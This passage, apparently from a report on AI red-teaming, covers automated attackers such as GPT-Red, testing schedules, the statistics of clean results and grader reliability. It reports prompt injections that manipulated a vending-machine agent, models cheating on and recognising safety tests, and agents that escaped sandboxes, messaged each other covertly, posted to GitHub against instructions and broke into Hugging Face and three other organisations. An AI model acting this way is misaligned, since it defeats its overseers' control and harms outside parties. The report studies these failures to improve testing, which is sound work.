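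The Anthropic researchers had consulted trust-and-safety professionals before they started. They warned workers about the content and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Microsoft's team says its testers need ways to disengage and access to mental health support. Pendse and colleagues propose further measures from other professions:

| Profession | Practice | Possible use in a red team |
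|---|---|---|
| Acting | Performers step out of a role and talk about how it felt | Testers use a separate account or chat program for hostile personas, then hold a debriefing |
| Social work | Managers give each person a varied caseload | Managers rotate testers between distressing and less distressing subjects |
| Conflict photography | Photographers watch for personal signs of stress and limit their exposure | Testers note changes in sleep, mood or drinking and cut back early |
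| Journalism | Newsrooms appoint staff who recognise distress among colleagues | Companies employ current or former red teamers part-time to help others find support |

These are reasonable ideas, but they need proper trials with red teamers. Offering a therapist may achieve little if people are afraid to use one. Organisers sometimes conclude that an event was safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that stigma or job insecurity could also explain this. Regular mood checks could help, though employees may reasonably see them as surveillance. Contractors often have no health benefits from the company.

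Confidentiality adds to the strain, because testers may think they can't talk to anyone about their work. Pendse and colleagues suggest that non-disclosure agreements may cover the attacks but not the tester's feelings about them, which would allow testers from different companies to support one another. Companies could easily remove the doubt by stating in the agreement that testers may discuss those feelings.

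### How automated testing works

Automated red teaming runs in a loop that can continue day and night. A program generates an attack, runs it against the target model and grades the response. It keeps successful attacks that differ from those it already has and uses them to generate more.

PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, provides components for most of this loop. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, these include collections of prompts, tools that rewrite them, strategies for longer conversations, and graders for text and other kinds of output. Staff still choose the objective and which components to use. The red team released the toolkit publicly, and in April 2025 Microsoft built it into an AI Red Teaming Agent that customers can use to scan their own applications.

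Grading is a weak point because even a small error rate matters at this scale. Suppose a program makes 100,000 attempts and 100 of them succeed. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will add about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses will be a real failure. A person then has to sort through the flagged responses, or the company has to trust another program to do it.

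It is also hard to keep finding new attacks. Automated attackers have tended either to repeat a method that worked or to invent new ones that didn't. In November 2024 OpenAI described a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A capable model first proposes many specific things the target shouldn't do, and a second model then learns to make the target do them. OpenAI rewards the second model for achieving each goal and for doing it differently from its past attempts.

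Many automated methods were also limited because they didn't behave much like ordinary users, who talk to a chatbot over several messages. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* describes an AI agent that holds plain-language conversations with the target and draws on several known types of attack during them.

### AI attackers in 2026

By July 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger automated attacker, which it describes in *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, such as the hidden instructions in Microsoft's example of a scammer's email. OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. If the defenders hadn't needed to complete the task, they could have done well by refusing to do anything.

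OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human red teamers. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

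This is strong evidence that AI can outperform people at finding attacks when the goal is clear and a program can check whether the attack worked. It doesn't show that AI is better at noticing harms that nobody has defined. OpenAI's staff specified what GPT-Red could control in each training scenario and what counted as success. OpenAI still uses human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red.

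OpenAI also uses these attacks to train its products, including the GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system's instructions, but part of that success may come from its familiarity with GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports fixed jailbreak tests in which half the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Astra's refusal rates were still high.

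Attacks from outside the company provide another check. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated indirect attacks, which hide instructions in other people's content. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. For 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely only on an attacker it built itself.

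Anthropic used automation on Fable 5 as well. Its automated attackers had up to 400 turns to get the model to perform offensive cybersecurity tasks, and could backtrack and try another route whenever the model blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and didn't represent real attacks. It had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

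### What people still decide

People still set the boundaries of automated testing, although AI now helps with this. In OpenAI's 2024 method, a model suggested specific goals for the attacker, but it worked within categories, such as illicit advice, that someone had to decide the company should forbid. A model can also suggest new categories, but it has no authority to decide what the company should allow.

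Some judgements depend on how a response would affect a person. Microsoft's red team has held long conversations with chatbots while playing users who were grieving or thinking of harming themselves. It worked with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. For Astra, OpenAI used simulated users to test many similar conversations. Simulations can show whether a model follows a written rule over many messages, but people have to decide whether the rule would protect someone in distress.

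Other cases require people to interpret a pattern. When Microsoft tested an image generator for gender bias, it requested scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying either person's gender. It generated 50 images for each prompt, and testers labelled the people in them by hand. A program could now do much of the labelling, but the company would still have to decide how much imbalance was acceptable, especially where the real workforce is unbalanced too.

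Some researchers hope automation will spare people the most unpleasant work. It can reduce the number of disturbing responses that people have to write or read. But Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will then overlook the remaining testers and spend less on their wellbeing. Those testers' work could also become harder, because the cases a program passes on to them will tend to be the most ambiguous or upsetting.

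For the email assistant, an automated attacker could send thousands of hostile messages to the test mailboxes, since a program can easily check whether private mail left the account. The company would still need a Spanish speaker to judge the fraudulent messages, and a person to decide whether sending a draft to the wrong colleague was an understandable mistake or a reason to delay the launch.

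## When is a model tested, and in which version?

Testing early gives the developer time to fix what testers find, but the model will change before customers use it. Testers who start late examine something close to the real product, but every week of delay is then expensive. For the email assistant, testers could study the underlying model months before launch and learn how well it writes fraudulent messages in Spanish, but not whether the approval screen stops those messages, because the engineers wouldn't have built it yet. Just before launch they could test the screen too, but a serious flaw in the model might then take weeks of retraining to fix.

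### OpenAI's four kinds of access

Ahmad and colleagues describe four versions of a model that OpenAI might give to outside testers:

| Version | What testing it can show | What testing it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restricts it, in time to guide its later training | How safe the released product will be, or the full extent of the model's abilities, since it is harder to use at this stage |
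| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether safeguards inside the model, such as refusals, work, and what its later training has enabled it to do | How safe the released product will be |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and the system | Whether some of the safeguards around the model, such as filters, work too | How well the company will detect abuse and enforce its rules, if those measures aren't running yet |
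| After release | How everything works together, including connected tools, monitoring and account bans | Problems early enough to protect the first users |

Testing without safeguards is important because, if an attacker gets past the refusals and filters, the harm depends on what the underlying model can do. A partly trained model is a poor guide to this, since it may fail at a dangerous task only because it follows instructions badly. Developers can instead prepare a "helpful-only" version, which they train to answer requests well but not to refuse them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers worked with such versions in 2026. Versions without safeguards often take separate engineering work, because the company doesn't need them for its products.

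*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards, and found that most reported only one or the other. Readers need the results without safeguards to judge how bad a successful attack would be, and the results with safeguards to judge how hard the attack would be. A developer that can run only two rounds of testing should probably test a helpful-only version and the nearly finished product.

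### Why results go out of date

Testers usually work on a checkpoint while the developer continues to train the model. A little more initial training may change the model's behaviour only slightly, but the later stages, which shape how it responds to requests, can change the very behaviour a red team measures.

Some of these changes make the model harder to test. Reinforcement learning often makes up much of the later training, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has studied its effects with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that as this training went on, models could increasingly favour the preferences of whatever was grading them over a user's instructions. OpenAI also found that by the end of the training, models in some scenarios reasoned elaborately about how someone might be checking or scoring them. The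 finished model might therefore behave well partly because it suspects a test, even if a checkpoint from the middle of training behaved well for ordinary reasons.

Results from an earlier checkpoint are sometimes still useful. If the checkpoint came nowhere near completing a dangerous task and the developer has trained it only a little since, the final model probably can't complete the task either. If it came close, the developer needs to test the final model again. Testers can quickly check whether a known attack works on the new version, but to show that no attack works, they have to search again.

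Published results don't always make clear which version the testers used. One disputed case is OpenAI's system card for o1, a 2024 reasoning model. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi concluded that the card's data didn't describe the o1 model OpenAI released. He also thought the tested model scored so poorly on many tests of dangerous capabilities that he wouldn't take those tests seriously as assessments.

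Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its published scores for GPT-6 Astra might come from a slightly different model than the one most people use in ChatGPT. According to a disclaimer, each score is the highest the model reached at any level of effort. Reporting the highest score is sensible for dangerous abilities, where the company needs to know the worst case. It would be misleading for refusals, because the model may refuse most reliably at a level of effort that customers don't use.

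### When to test again

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends testing at intervals throughout a model's life, whenever the risk may have risen significantly. One trigger is a model beating the previous best on general capability benchmarks, during training or after release. Another is a significant change to the system, such as adding web search, a longer context window, training for a specialised field or a service that lets customers train the model further. The third is progress by outside developers, whose software can get new abilities out of a model that hasn't changed.

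The email assistant would need new tests if the company replaced the underlying model. It would also need them if the company let the assistant open attachments, because a stranger could then hide instructions in a file, or if researchers published a new kind of attack on email assistants. Changing the colour of the approval button wouldn't normally justify another exercise, but moving the button might if customers started pressing it by accident.

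Not every change requires the full two weeks with four testers. The company could run its automated attacks on each new version and bring the testers back when the results shift or the assistant gains an ability. Automated attacks mostly cover known problems, though, so someone still has to decide when a change is large enough to create new ones.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week that spring to meet a May launch date. The story relied on three anonymous sources. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The tests were the company's first big chance to apply its new safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Employees complained about the schedule even though they expected the model to pass.

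A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests were done in a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had tested the model extensively, internally and externally, and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. OpenAI also promised to allow more time in future.

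OpenAI's preparedness team had known that time would be short, so it spent several weeks on dry runs and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to stand ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisory group reviewing the results to expect little time for analysis. In April, company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the team found anything alarming in the new tests.

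That fallback was a good idea because the company could have acted on a bad result without delaying the launch. But it only protects users if the earlier version is safe and the team has time to recognise a bad result. A hurried team is more likely to miss a subtle problem than an obvious one. The Post's account doesn't show that GPT-4o was dangerous or that the tests missed anything.

### From months to days

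In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had days to assess new models instead of the several months they once had, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). OpenAI also reportedly ran some tests on less advanced versions than the ones it released.

City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week for testing, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. The Financial Times also found that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to testing, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

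OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, using automated tools and tests of "near final" models. When Obsolete, a newsletter, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. The framework states what the company intends to do, so it can't show how many days a particular team had for testing.

OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable. Staff can run a set of tests far faster than they can devise one, and some of the months spent on GPT-4 probably went into learning how to test such a model at all. But human specialists' work is harder to shorten. Anthropic's minimum of 100 hours in each field comes to two and a half weeks for one person working full time. Three experts could do it in a week, but that would leave no time to fix what they found. The strength of the reply about near-final models depends on how close those models were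 to the final version, which outsiders can't judge without knowing what changed afterwards.

### Testing time in 2026

Little is publicly known about how long developers' own red teams now get before a launch. More is known about outside assessments, although most published figures come from special projects. Charnock and colleagues report that one employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in March testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. In November, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, covering training, testing and internal use.

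Evaluators can follow a model through many changes in a four-month embedded assessment, but not in a six-day one. Most outside testing, however, still consists of trying checkpoints over a remote connection before release. Developers have allowed anything from no pre-release access to more than 20 working days for this. *Evaluation Awareness*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says outside evaluators still lack the time and access for rigorous tests. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also addresses minimum testing periods.

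### Why the week before release may be too late

A longer test just before release would still miss anything that happened earlier, while the company was using the model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) points out that crash tests work for cars because a car mainly endangers people once customers drive it, but a powerful AI model can do harm before release. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Some of this could happen even during training.

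METR wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before they train it, and to test it for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. Forecasting matters because a dangerous model can be stolen for as long as the company keeps it, even if the company stops using it. METR still considers testing before release necessary, mainly because it can prevent harm by outside users.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models, while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's controls and working practices, which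 outsiders can't examine by questioning a finished model.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, made a similar case at a briefing that month, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). He said that models inside the labs hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that too little red teaming was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he didn't name any. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

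These incidents support the case for acting earlier, but they also complicate it, because the models did the damage during tests. An early test of a capable model with its safeguards off is a risky form of internal use, so the developer has to secure the test environment and monitor the model before the testers begin.

Some failures may also appear only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods and that behaved in unwanted ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in its restricted environment and then posted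 the results on GitHub.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of one at a time. When it then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had not seen the model seriously circumvent the safeguards since.

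OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a company should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to stop. This is a convincing argument for introducing a model gradually, and OpenAI now has gates at each stage of development. It is a weaker argument for relying on internal use to reveal problems, because a company couldn't take back a dangerous leak. OpenAI quickly withdrew the harmless GitHub post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

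### What earlier testing costs

Testing at more stages takes more expert time. Suppose a developer wants experts in four fields to spend 100 hours each on a model. One round takes 400 hours, and three rounds (during training, before internal use and before release) take 1,200. Some of the early work will be wasted, because later training may remove a problem or create a different one. If staff can't use the model until the results are in, the developer also loses some of the model's value for research, and competitors may not make their own staff wait.

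Bringing in outsiders earlier has other drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues list the risk to trade secrets, the chance that evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or unlawful, and the staff time taken from other work. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can, but argues that outside specialists can partly make up for this by studying scheming at several companies.

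A developer could limit the expense by running automated tests on many checkpoints and using experts only twice, before the model's first wide use inside the company and before its public release. The first expert round should focus on theft, sabotage and misuse by staff, and the second on what customers and strangers could do with the product. The developer would also need enough time after each round to fix the model and test it again.

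## How much testing is enough?

A developer that tests a model in several rounds must decide when to end each round. More attempts make testers more likely to find a rare failure, but no number of attempts can show that a model has none. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, warns that people often treat red teaming as a guarantee of safety. It describes the results as a snapshot of what can happen under specific conditions.

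### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests of a certain kind, and attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts produce no failures is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the model fails on average once in 10,000 requests, 5,000 attempts have only about a 39% chance of revealing a failure.

If n red-teaming attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate is about 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. So after 3,000 attempts without a failure, the model could still fail 0.1% of the time, or 1,000 times in a million comparable requests.

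| Clean attempts | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million requests | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer says that new safeguards have halved the failure rate, and a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection, finds no failures. With an old failure rate of 1%, that result is about 14 times as likely if the developer is right as it is if nothing has changed. With an old rate of 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so it is very weak evidence for the developer's claim.

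Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even 100,000 attempts without a failure can't double the odds in the developer's favour if the old failure rate was below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, but developers would need other kinds of evidence for one that was. Unlike a clean result, a single reproducible failure settles whether the model can produce the harmful output.

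### Attackers who learn

Red teamers' attempts are rarely independent, because a good tester uses each answer to choose the next attempt. Suppose 3,000 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each tried in 100 different wordings. If an idea that fails in one wording usually fails in the others, the team has tested closer to 30 cases than 3,000. The upper bound on the share that could succeed is then about 10% of such ideas, which is much less reassuring than 0.1% of requests.

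The 3/n rule is useful for estimating how often customers will run into a problem by accident, but it is little help in estimating how often a persistent attacker will cause one. Once an attacker finds a request that works, they can repeat it and share it, so a failure that was one in a million among ordinary requests may then happen nearly every time.

Adaptive testing is still better than fixed prompts at finding failures. *CART* (2026) describes an automated system that uses earlier results to decide where to look next, and reports that the system found a higher failure rate than fixed prompts did on every model with a baseline for comparison.

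Kaur shows that the value of a clean result from such a campaign depends on how well the campaign distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. In one invented example, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one clean run provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts testing for a 1-in-1,000 failure. If the campaign would break 90% of both, a clean run provides no evidence about which kind of model the team faced. Developers rarely know these percentages, but they could learn something about them by having the same team test an older model with known weaknesses.

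### Forecasting from a small test

A company may test a few thousand requests and then receive billions from its customers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to estimate how a model will behave at the larger scale. The method relies on the fact that a request the model usually refuses may still occasionally get a harmful answer if someone keeps repeating it. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer on any one attempt the request's elicitation probability.

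They first estimate this probability for every request in a small test, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it to predict how likely the riskiest request in a much larger set is to produce a harmful answer.

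They can then estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests, which can be high even if no single request is especially dangerous. For example, 10,000 requests that each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

The researchers tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Underestimates, the more dangerous error, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

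With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a developer could still use it to distinguish a negligible risk from one that needs attention before launch. The method also did well when there was no attacker. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05.

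These results depend on the test requests coming from the same source as the later ones and on nobody adapting their attacks to the model. The larger sets were also at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones, so a forecast for billions of requests would go well beyond what the study checked.

### Counting what nobody has found

Another approach estimates the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between two teams' findings. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and software engineers adapted it for inspecting code. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a model, another finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, then its 30 findings imply a total of about 100:

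40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 that neither has seen.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently on the same version of the model, and that someone can tell when two findings describe the same flaw. It also assumes that the flaws one team finds are no easier for the other team to find than the rest. This is seldom true, because some flaws are obvious and both teams find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the teams had 20 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimate would be only 60 flaws in total, with 10 unseen. If the teams specialise in different areas, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high.

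Even when the assumptions hold, chance alone gives the example a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130 flaws. With language models, it is also hard to decide what counts as one flaw, since a hundred successful prompts may all exploit the same weakness. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen flaws are. Still, it takes little extra work. The email assistant's four testers could spend the first week in two pairs that don't compare notes, and a small overlap between the pairs' findings would be a good reason to keep looking.

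### When graders disagree

All these calculations depend on recognising a failure when it happens. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers, which two of Meta's older models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, gave under an automated attack. Depending on the grader and the model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. When one of the researchers labelled the answers by hand, the rate was 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3.

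The graders all agreed that 10 of the answers were successful attacks and that 918 were not. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successful. Some disagreements came from different standards for harm. When an attack asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two graders flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Others were mistakes, as when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

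The success rate also depended on which scores counted as a success. One grader scored answers from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when counting scores of 3 or more, and 1.3% when counting only 5s.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the grader misses failures. One of the eight graders missed 21 of the 48 hand-labelled successful attacks. If a developer's grader caught only the same share of failures, 3,000 attempts with no detected failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.18%, instead of 0.1%.

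Graders that look for set phrases are especially prone to false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that they catch about 90% of successful attacks but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. In one testing program it describes, most of the reported successes were actually refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

Wan and colleagues recommend checking a grader against a small sample that people have labelled. Their labels came from one person, who could judge whether code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was true. People may be most needed to judge severity. In *CART*'s tests, independent graders mostly agreed on whether an attack had succeeded, but their risk scores were less consistent.

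### Why attack success rates don't compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer or which attack works better. Two exercises may use different requests, attackers or graders, or count attempts differently. Suppose each attempt on a model has a 1% chance of success. A company that counts each attempt separately will report 1%. A company that gives its attackers 15 independent tries at each goal, and counts the goal as reached if any try works, will report 14%.

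For this reason, the 5.4% success rate of Anthropic's automated attacks on Fable 5 isn't comparable with the 0.3% that people achieved against the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November competition. A company's own figures also stop being comparable if it changes its grader between models.

Comparisons are more reliable when the same attackers pursue the same goals under the same rules, but even then the choice of grader can change the result. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, one grader rated Llama-2 as easier to attack than Llama-3 (4.4% against 1.9%), and another rated it as harder (3.5% against 7.7%). Hand labels showed little difference between the two models. The graders agreed more when the gap was large. All eight rated a second attack, which suppressed refusals by altering the model's internal workings, as more effective than the first by 58 to 91 percentage points.

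### When a model recognises the test

Running more tests doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises them. This evaluation awareness is now common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Anthropic examined its Mythos 5.2 model's internal activity during automated safety audits and found evidence in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company's system card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether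 the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests with the same models in similar situations during real use. The tests covered long tasks in which a model comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

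A small experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 found that a model can also look better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1. The experiment took a few days and used only one task, and the post calls its results tentative. They don't necessarily contradict the OpenAI study, because the added line told the model about the test and also hinted at its purpose.

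A model's awareness that it is being tested can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model taking a web-search benchmark identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats evaluation awareness as part of a wider question about whether test results hold outside the test. The company uses fixed tests for known risks, and adversarial audits to stress-test a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It also simulates deployment and monitors models during training and internal use. This combination is sensible because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test, but monitoring can't replace testing for harms that a company could not undo.

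### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a budget, such as two weeks or 10,000 attempts. A budget is easy to plan, but its size may depend more on the launch date than on the risk. Before testing starts, a developer can use Kaur's calculations to work out what a clean result would prove. If the budget is too small to support the claim the developer wants to make, it can increase the budget or make a more modest claim.

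A second rule is to stop when testers find few new flaws. The company first has to decide what counts as new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique, confirmed flaws per unit of time. It separately measures how many kinds of threat the testing has covered and how much the successful attacks differ from known ones. These measures matter because a team can keep finding variations on one flaw, or stop finding flaws in one area while ignoring another.

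The number of findings can also fall because the testers have run out of ideas. *ARES* (2026) describes an automated system that attacks a model and then repairs it. The system found flaws at a rate of 63.5% before the repair and 4.3% afterwards, which the paper presents as evidence that the repair was comprehensive. The improvement is large, but the same system searched both times, and a different attacker might have found more. The remaining failures tended to involve more complex reasoning or ambiguous cases. When findings become rare, it is better to bring in new testers or a new method, and to stop only if those also find little.

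The third option is to set a threshold in advance, as safety frameworks do for some dangers. This prevents the company from lowering its standard after a disappointing result. But if the company keeps retesting, a flawed model can pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. If the company tests ten versions that are all equally flawed, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A threshold also covers only the harms that the company chose to measure.

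These rules work better together. For the email assistant, the company could treat the two weeks of manual testing as a minimum and extend it if either pair of testers found a new serious flaw in the last three days. It could also require 30,000 varied automated attacks on the final version with no leaks of private mail. Even if those attacks were independent, that result would still be consistent with up to 100 leaks per million comparable hostile emails, so the company would also need to monitor the assistant after launch and be able to switch it off quickly.

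## How is the testing kept safe and lawful?

The email assistant's testers use fake mailboxes so that a successful attack can't reach a real customer. Tests of the most capable models need much stronger barriers, because testers may remove a model's safeguards, give it tools and tell it to break into a system. If the barriers fail, the model may attack a stranger's computers. A successful test can also produce dangerous material, such as a working attack or accurate instructions for making a weapon.

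### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters its products use to block risky hacking. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with one narrow route for installing software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that route and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers, and used accounts on four other services.

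OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training two months earlier, when agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave one another messages and get online. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant it was. They had the affected service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. The agents were online again by July 8 and inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

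The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The choice of tasks made the problem worse, because the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A test can therefore be more dangerous if it includes tasks that may be impossible and gives the model no acceptable way to stop.

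OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

### An open connection at a contractor

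OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins before the review.

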